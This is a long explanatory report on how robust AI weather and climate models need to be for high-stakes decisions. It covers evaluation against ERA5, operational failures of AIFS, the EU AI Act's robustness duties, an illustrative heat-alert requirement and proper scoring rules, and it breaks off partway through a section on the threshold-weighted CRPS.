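# How robust AI weather and climate models must be for high-stakes decisions, and how research results compare with operational reliability

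## AI forecasts and climate projections in high-stakes decisions

For decades, national weather services have forecast the weather by solving equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. Since about 2022, AI weather models have caught up with this method. These models are neural networks trained on past atmospheric states, and they can produce a ten-day global forecast in a minute or two on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leading producer of global forecasts, made its own AI model fully operational on 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). Researchers are also testing AI models for climate projection, which looks decades ahead.

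Emergency managers, grid operators, farmers and engineers act on AI forecasts and climate projections. Their highest-stakes decisions tend to concern rare weather, which has very few examples in the past data used to train these models. How robust a model must be depends on how the forecast will be used and what happens if the forecast is wrong.

### From observation to warning

Weather forecasts start with measurements. *How weather forecasts are created*, from the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, lists satellites, ground stations, marine sensors, upper-air instruments, radar and thunderstorm locators as sources. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), its system alone takes in around 800 million observations a day. That still leaves gaps, for instance over the oceans, and a forecast model needs a value at every point of its grid. Data assimilation fills the gaps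 by blending the observations with a short forecast that started a few hours earlier. One reading can correct several quantities at once. In a Met Office example, a measured fall in air pressure also changes the wind estimate, because pressure and wind are related in known ways. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the current atmosphere and the starting point for the new forecast.

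A forecast model carries the analysis forward in time. The lead time is the interval between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. The Met Office's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes the post-processing that makes the raw output fit for most users. Models smooth out hills and valleys, so corrections for height and terrain restore some local detail in temperature and wind. Statistical corrections adjust probabilities that past observations have shown to be too high or too low. Moving data from one grid to another also takes care, since the wrong method can flatten a rainfall extreme or put rain where the model had none.

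The Met Office's 300 or so meteorologists compare model output with incoming observations and adjust the forecast, as *Forecasting the weather* explains. The chief meteorologist on shift decides on severe weather warnings up to seven days ahead, and colours them yellow, amber or red according to the impact the weather could have and how likely that impact is. The colour therefore depends on a judgement about consequences as well as the atmosphere, so no forecast model sets it alone.

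AI could be used at any of these stages. The Met Office mentions quality control of observations, data assimilation, the replacement of parts of physical models, post-processing and risk products for particular users. The most visible change so far is the use of AI weather models to produce the forecast from the analysis, though they do not usually produce the analysis itself. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the analysis produced by ECMWF's physics-based system, so any change in that analysis also affects the AI forecast.

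ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns to forecast directly from observations. AI-DOP processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows and then forecasts ahead. It was developed with carefully prepared past data, but in real time it has to handle gaps, delays, faulty readings, and planned and unplanned changes in the observing system.

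### How the two kinds of model produce a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and solves equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics in short time steps. It approximates processes smaller than a box, such as those inside clouds. ECMWF's physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has a grid spacing of about 9 km. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the standard public benchmark for AI weather models, reports that a 15-day IFS run takes about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes of 128 cores each. With data assimilation included, users receive the forecast roughly six to seven hours after its nominal start.

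GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, shows the other method. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, give the network two atmospheric states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and it returns the state six hours ahead:

$$\hat{x}_{t+6h} = f(x_t,\; x_{t-6h})$$

Each state $x$ holds 227 quantities at about a million grid points, or some 235 million numbers. The network takes its own output as the next input, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised processor. Lam and colleagues fitted the function $f$, which contains no equation of motion, by adjusting 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded states over 39 years of past weather as far as they could.

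This procedure can produce physically impossible output. The pre-operational version of AIFS often forecast negative rainfall, and it sometimes forecast more convective rain than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems by constraining the last layer of the network. One function sets negative values to zero, and another makes convective rain a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. These constraints also improved the rainfall forecasts. However, they enforce only the limits that are explicitly specified, and the team did not try to enforce conservation of mass or energy.

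Both kinds of model can give a deterministic forecast, with one value for each place and time, or an ensemble forecast, made up of several runs. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow, and a single run cannot show how far off it may be. The IFS ensemble has for years consisted of a control run and 50 other members that start from slightly different states. If ten of the 50 predict a storm over a city, the raw probability is 20%.

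If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, an AI weather model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting a weak storm spread across both tracks, which cannot occur. One remedy is to train the model to produce an ensemble from the start. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a model trained this way, using a score for probability forecasts. Its ensemble members begin from the varied starting states of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

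Most published studies compare an AI weather model with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the IFS. ECMWF first made HRES identical to the control run of its ensemble, then removed the duplicate in the May 2026 upgrade. The old HRES data stream is now called "ENS control". The comparisons remain valid for the years they cover.

### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and the choice of truth

The 39 years of past weather come from a reanalysis, which runs one fixed assimilation system over the whole archive of observations. This is needed because raw observations are patchy and the original analyses of past decades came from a succession of different models. ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, supplied the training data for most current AI weather models. According to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, it has hourly fields from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km and runs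 five days behind the present.

ERA5 is a reconstruction, and its quality varies. It represents large-scale pressure and upper-air wind well, but its rainfall can differ greatly from rain gauge measurements, which is why Rasp and colleagues call their own rainfall scores a placeholder. It can also underestimate extremes. When the storm Egon reached the French coast in January 2017, instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 m/s, but ERA5 has 32.7 m/s. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues show in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that its successor ERA6, on a 14 km grid, has 38.7 m/s. The first ERA6 data are due towards the end of 2027. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would get a perfect score when tested against ERA5, even though it would have underforecast Egon's maximum gust by a fifth.

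Comparing an AI weather model with HRES is also difficult because the two start from different estimates of the atmosphere. HRES would show an error at hour zero, before it had forecast anything, if it were scored against ERA5. Lam and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, HRES-fc0, from the zero-hour fields of successive HRES forecasts. They scored HRES against HRES-fc0 and GraphCast against ERA5. This scoring is the basis for their well-known result that GraphCast did significantly better than HRES on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

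This arrangement is reasonable, though it evaluates each model against its own truth. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) recommends the cleaner approach of directly comparing only models that start from the same analysis, and using that analysis as the truth. In its calculations that followed this rule, GraphCast still outperformed HRES on the three surface variables tested, so the choice of truth alone does not explain GraphCast's advantage.

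Forecasts that start from the reanalysis can also benefit from later observations. For a midnight UTC start, ERA5 includes observations up to nine hours later, while the live analysis includes them only up to three hours later. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when the two windows match. WeatherBench 2 starts forecasts at midnight and noon, and Rasp and colleagues cite a difference of up to 5% in GraphCast's error from the extra hours of observations.

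### From forecasts to climate projections

A climate projection, unlike a forecast, assumes a path of greenhouse gas emissions and estimates the statistics of weather decades ahead, such as how often a river basin will have three days of extreme rain. Physics-based climate models need a great deal of computing time for this, and their grids are usually too coarse to represent a single town.

AI can help with both problems. A climate emulator is a fast learned model that imitates a climate model or the observed climate over years to centuries, so researchers can run many more variants than they otherwise could. Downscaling derives local detail from a climate model's coarse output, and an AI version learns the link between coarse and fine fields from examples. Both reproduce errors in the model or record they imitate. They must also describe a warmer climate that has not happened yet, which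 weather models do not have to do in the same way. Forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, but nobody can check a projection for 2070 before building the infrastructure that relies on it.

### The decisions, and which error hurts

If protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$, acting pays on average whenever the probability $p$ of the event exceeds $C/L$. When the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%. A forecast system that gives 3% when the true probability is 8% then leads to the wrong decision, even though the error is only five percentage points.

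Evacuation decisions are made days ahead, and a missed event is by far the worse error because people can die. False alarms also cost money and may make people less willing to leave the next time. Heat alerts have a similar lead time, and the difference in harm between the two errors is even greater. Opening cool rooms and checking on the elderly costs little, so the dangerous error is a forecast that is too cool on the hottest days. For an electricity grid, both too little and too much reserve cause losses. A shortage on a day of high demand and weak wind may cause blackouts, which do more damage in any one event than the small, recurring expense of paying for idle plants.

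For farmers who depend on rain, sowing too early can do more harm than sowing too late. They need to predict the start of the wet season weeks ahead. If they sow on a forecast of rain that does not last, the seed germinates and dies, and they can lose the seed, the labour and sometimes the season. Waiting too long loses part of the yield. Flood defences and building standards depend on projections decades ahead. For these, underestimating the hazard is the worst error, because a wall built too low gives too little protection for as long as it stands. Overestimating the hazard wastes money needed elsewhere.

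When strong cold fronts chill the shallow coastal waters of Texas, endangered sea turtles become too lethargic to swim, and most die unless someone rescues them. *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) describes a neural network that has predicted these events since the late 2000s. In January 2010, barge operators interrupted traffic based on its forecast for the first time, with 48 hours' notice. The lead time has since grown to 120 hours. Volunteers and shippers who use the forecasts have the most difficulty learning, at longer lead times, when the cold spell will end, which determines how long the barges wait.

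### Robustness, operational reliability and calibration

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when conditions or inputs differ from those it was built and tested on. It is always relative to a particular kind of change. For example, a model might handle a record heatwave well but perform poorly when a satellite fails.

Operational reliability is dependable performance in live use, which means that the system delivers forecasts on time, works with real-time inputs and still performs well in rare events. Engineers would call this "reliability", but forecasters use that word for the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days forecast to have an 80% chance of rain. The Met Office uses the word in this sense when it writes that raw ensemble probabilities are not always perfectly reliable. "Calibration"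 is a less ambiguous name for this property.

An ensemble can be well calibrated over a year and still fail to arrive on the night of a storm, while a service that never misses a delivery can give an 80% probability to events that happen half the time. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, so it is hard to check for rare events, where it matters most. An event that strikes a town once in fifty years provides almost no cases to compare with the forecasts.

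### Research tests and live conditions

| | Research test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Past data, complete and consistent | Real-time data, with gaps and delays |
| Model version | Fixed throughout the test | The model, or the analysis it starts from, changes |
| Weather | Averages over the globe and many dates | One place, perhaps on its worst day |
| Outcome | A score | A decision, with unequal costs of error |

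Early evidence suggested that the difference in the first row matters little. Rasp and colleagues tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model from Huawei, starting each from ERA5 and then from the operational analysis. The scores for 2020 were very similar, even for Pangu-Weather, which had received no further training on the operational data. The researchers concluded that the models could handle the difference.

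That was one year of one analysis system, and the analysis changes over time. In 2025 AIFS began to produce what ECMWF (2026) called "rain pox", blobs of unphysical rainfall far from any real weather system. One cause was a change in the initial soil moisture that came with a new version of the IFS. AIFS had only just added soil moisture as a variable, and GraphCast does not take it as an input. Adding soil moisture made AIFS more useful for drought forecasting but also introduced another possible source of error.

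The next upgrade of the IFS, Cycle 50r1, degraded AIFS forecasts more broadly in testing. The ECMWF Newsletter reported that when the first version of AIFS started from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, although the AI model had not changed and the new analysis was supposed to be better. ECMWF had five months of prototype data to test remedies, and it trained the second version of AIFS partly on analyses from the new system before both went live in May 2026.

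*AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that such retraining on the operational analysis ties a model's skill to that source of starting data. The model's developers keep a companion model trained only on ERA5. A weather service that wants to run another organisation's AI model from its own analysis has the same problem, and a score on ERA5 does not measure how much skill the model would lose when started from that analysis.

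## What laws, standards and weather services require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires any AI system in its high-risk class to be robust. It gives no figure for how much loss of skill is acceptable when a weather service starts an AI model from a new analysis. On the European Commission's current reading, most weather forecasting falls outside the high-risk class, so the requirement would not apply to it.

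### Article 15 of the AI Act

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies or public bodies that supply a system, must declare its accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not list the metrics, so a company selling heat forecasts might declare an average error over a whole continent, and a city that bought the forecasts would not know how often they miss the hottest days.

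For robustness, the article requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. For an AI weather model, the surroundings plausibly include the analysis it starts from. If so, a provider would have to prepare for inconsistencies like the change in soil moisture that contributed to AIFS's "rain pox". The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do so, but does not require them.

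Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement probably would not cover AIFS, because ECMWF retrains it between versions, but it could cover a service that used AI forecasts in data assimilation and kept training the model on the resulting analyses. Cybersecurity measures must address inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data.

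Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong or conditions go beyond set limits. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), adds in a non-binding guide that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if its provider cannot guarantee robustness. Stopping is a sensible default for a machine that could injure someone, but it is much less safe for a warning service, because people may take the absence of a flood warning to mean that no flood is coming. A forecast system that stops itself therefore needs a backup, and someone has to tell users about the change.

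### Flood warnings, power grids and emergency dispatch

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, or if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Two of the listed uses are close to weather forecasting: emergency calls and the dispatch of emergency services (point 5(d)), and safety components of critical infrastructure such as roads, water and electricity (point 2).

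Emergency dispatch is the clearest case of high-risk use. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page list software that sorts emergency calls by urgency as high-risk. They also list a wildfire tool that predicts how a fire will develop and then either triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them, even though staff still make the decision.

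A flood-warning system that only produces forecasts is outside point 5(d). The Commission gives the example of software that identifies flood-prone regions, models the spread of wildfires and monitors the weather, because such software is not intended to decide when or where to send emergency services. The Commission does apply point 5(d) to a tool that interprets flood or wildfire risk before a probable emergency to help commanders decide where to station firefighters or flood barriers. However, it exempts this tool under Article 6(3)(d), which covers preparatory tasks, because human analysts and the commander confirm the result.

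The wildfire tool and the exempt tool are similar. Both turn a hazard forecast into advice on where crews should be, and both leave the decision to people. They seem to differ in how specific the advice is and how close the emergency is. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that, under the draft, human involvement alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk class. Nor does a restriction in the terms of use if the provider's marketing promotes a high-risk use. If a company added advice on where to send rescue boats to its flood forecasts, its system would therefore probably become high-risk, even if the underlying weather model stayed the same.

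Flood forecasting can also come under point 2. The high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples include one that links live water levels to the management of locks where flooding threatens road traffic, and another that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

The same examples exclude most grid forecasts, including those of energy demand, impending outages and grid imbalances. The Commission argues that an outage forecast only gives the control room more options, and that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one. This argument addresses false alarms but not missed outages. An operator who has come to rely on the warnings may take no precautions before an outage that the system fails to predict.

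The reasoning on imbalance forecasts is harder to follow. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead grid operators and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it finds no direct link between the system and potential harm. Yet SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's account of the draft, explains that a system can be a safety component purely because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The Commission may be relying on the word "directly", which the Act uses in describing such failures, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* shows. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions on functions such as shutdown, but not in another, where a human operator checks the anomalies.

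These are draft positions. Legal 500 reports that the consultation closed in July 2026 and that the Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November.

A single AI weather model could supply every system described here. If its forecasts fail in a rare storm, the error passes into the dispatch tool. The tool's provider is responsible for robustness, but the developer of the weather model may not be. The 2026 amendments to the Act address part of this problem. Legal 500 notes that they require written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components for high-risk systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A dispatch company that builds an AI weather model into its product would presumably need such an agreement, but it is less clear whether a company that only downloads a public forecast would.

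### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

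Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities, which would include many dispatch systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Developers of AI weather models often release new versions. AIFS, for example, received its second version about fifteen months after the first became operational, and it is not obvious whether such retraining would count as a significant design change.

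### The missing thresholds

Details on how to measure robustness would have to come from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews each standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's timeline shows only one standard, on quality management, published by October 2026.

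The robustness standard is at an early stage, sixteen months before the Annex III duties begin. On 4 August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness, as Parts 4 and 5 of the prEN 18229 series. The split matches the Commission's original request, which lists the two as separate items, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* shows. The draft usually cited for robustness is still prEN 18229-2, but this reference is out of date. By July 2026 a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), gave that draft's title as "Transparency". AESIA's guide of December 2025 had called it the future "foundational standard" for assessing accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its contents as high-level requirements for AI systems in general,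 with a method for adapting them to particular fields.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions of Article 15. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. Providers then have to interpret the duty themselves, so two could test similar systems quite differently and both claim to comply.

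One defence of the law is that it covers both recruitment software and flood-control locks, so it cannot set a single robustness threshold for both. Tamponi and colleagues largely agree. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a test must specify which aspect of performance has to remain stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. They would keep general standards for shared principles and add standards for particular fields, supported by a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could add to. When they wrote, the planned standards were less detailed than this.

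General definitions of robustness are not enough for weather models. Tamponi and colleagues consider but reject as too abstract the idea that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. AESIA's guide applies a test of this kind to software that detects false reports of crime, changing 5% of the words in a report at random and measuring how much the result varies. This makes sense for a report, whose truth does not depend on a few words. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states should produce clearly different forecasts ten days later. An AI weather model whose ten-day forecast barely responded to small changes in the starting state would do well on a stability test, but an ensemble built from it could be badly overconfident.

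An international draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. These methods could help a provider test many more inputs than it could by hand. The standard provides only a methodology, so the provider or a regulator still has to decide which disturbances matter for flood forecasts and how many misses are too many.

### What weather centres check

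NSF NCAR, the atmospheric research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, has published priorities for responsible AI that apply much more directly to forecasting than the AI Act does. Besides measuring traditional accuracy, it plans to check whether a model's output is physically plausible and how the model performs under diverse conditions and on data outside its training sample. It also plans to develop validation protocols for specific applications and methods for quantifying uncertainty, and to document each model's limits clearly. These are good criteria for a model used in emergencies, but the published priorities only commit NCAR to developing tests and do not include a pass mark.

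An important test before a model goes live is a parallel run, in which the new version produces forecasts alongside the current one for weeks or months. A scorecard then shows whether the new version is better or worse for each variable, region and lead time. Testing ahead of the 2026 upgrade let ECMWF retrain AIFS before the new analysis could degrade its live forecasts. The rain pox, which appeared when AIFS was already operational, shows that a weather service has to repeat its acceptance tests whenever the inputs change.

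A scorecard compares two versions of a model, so it can show that the new one is better without showing that either is good enough to support an evacuation. Improvement on thousands of ordinary days can also hide worse forecasts on the few days that matter most. The Met Office requires forecaster review for severe weather warnings, so even a model that has passed every test cannot issue one by itself. This is only a partial safeguard, because it works only if the meteorologist has grounds to doubt the forecast, such as conflicting observations or a different result from another model. This is one reason to keep a physics-based model running as a fallback.

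Article 15, the Commission's draft examples and NSF NCAR's priorities do not include a numerical limit on missed extreme events. A city that wants one has to set its own, most likely in its contract with the forecast provider.

### An illustration: a testable requirement for a city heat alert

The requirement below is invented, including its numbers. Its structure follows an account of robustness by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, which Tamponi and colleagues cite. In this account, a claim of robustness needs a target that should stay stable, a modifier that might disturb it, a domain in which the claim holds and a tolerance.

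| Item | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Event | The daily maximum temperature, averaged over six official stations, reaches 35 °C |
| Area | The whole city, under a single alert |
| Lead time | Alert issued by 07:00, two days before the day concerned |
| Truth dataset | Quality-controlled readings from the six stations |
| Test period | Ten past summers left out of training, then one summer of parallel running |
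| Alert rule | Issue an alert when the forecast probability is 20% or more |
| Misses | At most 5% of event days, and none on days of 39 °C or more |
| False alarms | At most half of all alerts |
| Calibration | When the forecast probability is 10–30%, the event follows on 10–30% of those days |
| Missing inputs | With an analysis six hours old, misses stay below 10% and the forecaster receives a notice |
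| Fallback | A physics-based ensemble, corrected for the same stations and ready every day by 07:00 |

Station readings are the ground truth because they reflect the temperature people in the city experience, whereas a single ERA5 grid box can mix hot streets with cooler countryside.

Suppose a summer has 90 days and six of them reach 35 °C. Ten summers then contain 60 such days and 840 cooler ones. The 5% limit allows three misses, which leaves 57 correct alerts, and the limit on false alarms allows another 57 alerts on cooler days. Those 57 false alarms are half of all alerts but less than 7% of the cooler days. A contract that specifies only "a false-alarm rate below 10%" could mean either measure, and a provider could choose the one that makes its forecasts look better.

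The separate rule for 39 °C is needed because the three permitted misses could otherwise fall on the three hottest days of the decade. A system could then meet the 5% limit but fail in the conditions the city bought it for. The rule is strict but hard to test, because ten summers may include only two or three such days, and passing on so few is weak evidence.

Calibration needs to be listed separately because it does not guarantee useful alerts. A system that gave a probability of 7% every day would be almost perfectly calibrated over the ten summers, since the event occurs on 60 of the 900 days. But it would miss every event because it would never reach the 20% trigger. The city should set the trigger itself, by weighing the burden of an alert against the harm of a missed one.

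The summer of parallel running shows whether forecasts arrive by 07:00, whether the system copes with real delays and whether forecasters receive the notices they should. The ten past summers are needed to test the 5% limit on the miss rate, because one summer has only about six event days and a single miss would give a rate of 17%. Ten summers that the model wasn't trained on may be difficult to obtain, because developers like to train on as much data as they can. The city might have to ask for a version trained without those years.

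To test the effect of missing inputs, the provider can rerun the past summers from an analysis six hours older than normal and count the misses again. The contract should also cover inputs that arrive but look wrong. If soil moisture, for example, is outside the range in the training data, the system should withhold the AI forecast, switch to the fallback and notify the forecaster on duty.

The fallback forecast should meet the same limits on misses and false alarms, or the city should know in advance how far the fallback falls short. The fallback may also start from the same analysis as the AI model, so a failure in data assimilation could stop both. The city would then need a second backup that does not depend on that analysis, such as a forecast from another centre or the previous day's forecast for the same date.

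## Why average accuracy says little about rare events

The heat-alert requirement counts errors on the days that matter to the city, but most published comparisons of weather models report an average error over the globe and many dates. Suppose a model is wrong by 1 °C on 84 ordinary summer days and by 4 °C on six very hot ones, an average error of 1.2 °C. A new version is wrong by 0.8 °C on the ordinary days and 5 °C on the hot ones. Its average error is about 1.1 °C, so it looks better even though it is less accurate on the hot days.

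Most AI weather models also learn by minimising an average error, which affects how they forecast extremes in the first place.

### Squared error and the mean of the possible outcomes

The usual measure is the mean squared error. For $n$ forecasts $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

One error of 4 °C counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 °C. This might seem to push a model towards getting extremes right, but it does the opposite when the weather is uncertain. Before the event, the outcome is a random quantity $Y$, and the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

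$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains given today's information, and no choice of $x$ can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the mean of the possible outcomes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that training on absolute error has a similar effect, because the best forecast is then the median.

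Suppose that, given today's information, tomorrow's maximum temperature in a city is normally distributed with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecast of 36 °C has an expected squared error of 4, and a forecast of 37 °C has one of 5. A model that perfectly minimizes expected squared error will therefore forecast 36 °C on every such day, even though the temperature will exceed 39 °C on about 6.7% of them.

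A single physics-based run gives one possible outcome rather than the mean. If the physics were perfect and the run started from one of the plausible states of the atmosphere, its temperature for the city would be a random draw from the same distribution as the real one. It would exceed 39 °C as often as the real temperature does, but it would predict only one in fifteen of the days that actually get that hot. Its expected squared error would be 8, twice that of the mean forecast, because both the run and the outcome vary. The mean forecast has the lower error even though it contains no more information about the atmosphere. Biegert and colleagues therefore argue that squared error gives an unfair advantage to AI models trained to minimize it.

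On a weather map, averaging blurs storms whose position is uncertain. Forecasters call the cause the double penalty. A storm forecast in slightly the wrong place produces one error where the storm is missing and another where it wrongly appears, while a forecast with no storm produces only the first. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) works out the cost for a wave-like feature of amplitude $A$, with $\ell$ waves around the globe, that a forecast displaces by an angle $\Delta\theta$:

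$$\mathrm{MSE} = A^2\,[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)]$$

By this formula, a displacement of 50 km produces about 1,300 times as much mean squared error for a feature with a wavelength of 200 km as for one of 8,000 km. (The paper gives a ratio of 1,600, from an approximation that holds only for small displacements.) Leaving out the smaller feature produces an error of $A^2/2$, half as much as misplacing it by 50 km.

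A model can also keep the feature and weaken it. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much weakening is optimal. They scale the outcome to a standard deviation of 1 and let the forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}] = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

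The error is smallest when the forecast's variation, as a fraction of natural variation ($\sigma$), equals its correlation with observations ($\rho$). At a correlation of 0.6, the forecast with the smallest error shows 60% of the natural variation and has an error of 0.64, while a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 0.80. Below a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has a larger error than one that gives the long-term average every day. Correlation generally falls first at small scales and long lead times, so minimizing the error weakens small, intense features first.

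Subich and colleagues tested a remedy for blurred forecasts on GraphCast, whose grid spacing is about 28 km. The model's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts vary as much as real weather, was only 1,250 km. They trained it further with a modified loss that separates errors in the strength of features from mismatches between the forecast and real patterns. This improved the effective resolution to 160 km and produced better forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. Much of the blurring therefore came from the training objective, so a weak peak in a forecast is poor evidence that the network cannot represent a strong storm.

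### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask which forecast came closest. This seems a fair way to compare forecasts, but it favours whoever exaggerates.

In the city example, days above 39 °C average about 39.9 °C, so a perfect mean forecast of 36 °C is about 3.9 °C too low on those days. It is about 0.3 °C too high on the others, and the two errors cancel when weighted by the number of days. If an evaluator selects only hotter days, the average error grows even though the forecasts are the same. They are 4.7 °C too low on days above 40 °C and 5.6 °C too low on days above 41 °C.

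Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that with the forecaster's information held fixed, an ideal mean forecast is too low on outcomes above a threshold, and raising the threshold never narrows the gap. Underprediction that grows with severity therefore doesn't show whether an AI model has a ceiling on the values it can forecast. An ideal forecast can show this pattern, and a model with a ceiling would show it too.

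A forecaster who gives 39.9 °C every day has a mean squared error of 0.6 on days above 39 °C, against 15.6 for the perfect mean forecast. Over all days, the errors are 19 and 4 respectively, so anyone who looked only at the hot days would choose the wrong forecaster.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, 1.61 against 2.12. When the first forecaster knew most of what determined the outcome, the extremist did worse even on the extremes. This suggests that the dilemma is more serious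 seven days ahead, when outcomes are harder to predict, than one day ahead.

The same bias can affect public judgement. An Italian court convicted six scientists in 2012 after they failed to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Forecasters who expect to be blamed only for missed disasters have a reason to warn every time.

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by grouping days according to the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can examine every day on which a model forecast more than 39 °C, because they could have selected those days before knowing the outcome. This check leaves out misses, so it is not enough on its own. The city's contract addresses this by limiting both misses and false alarms, so a provider who issued an alert every day would fail it.

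### Scores that count false alarms

For probability forecasts, there are scores that leave no advantage in exaggerating. A score $S(F,y)$ assigns a number to a forecast distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$, with lower numbers better. It is a proper score if, when outcomes follow a distribution $G$, no other forecast has a lower expected score than $G$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)]$$

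The simplest example is the Brier score, for an event that either happens or does not. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

$$\mathrm{BS} = (p-o)^2$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

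Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of at most $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error. If the city reaches 40 °C, a single-value forecast of 36 °C scores 4 °C, while the full distribution scores 2.9 °C because it included some probability of hotter weather.

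The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight $w(z)$ that the evaluator fixes in advance:

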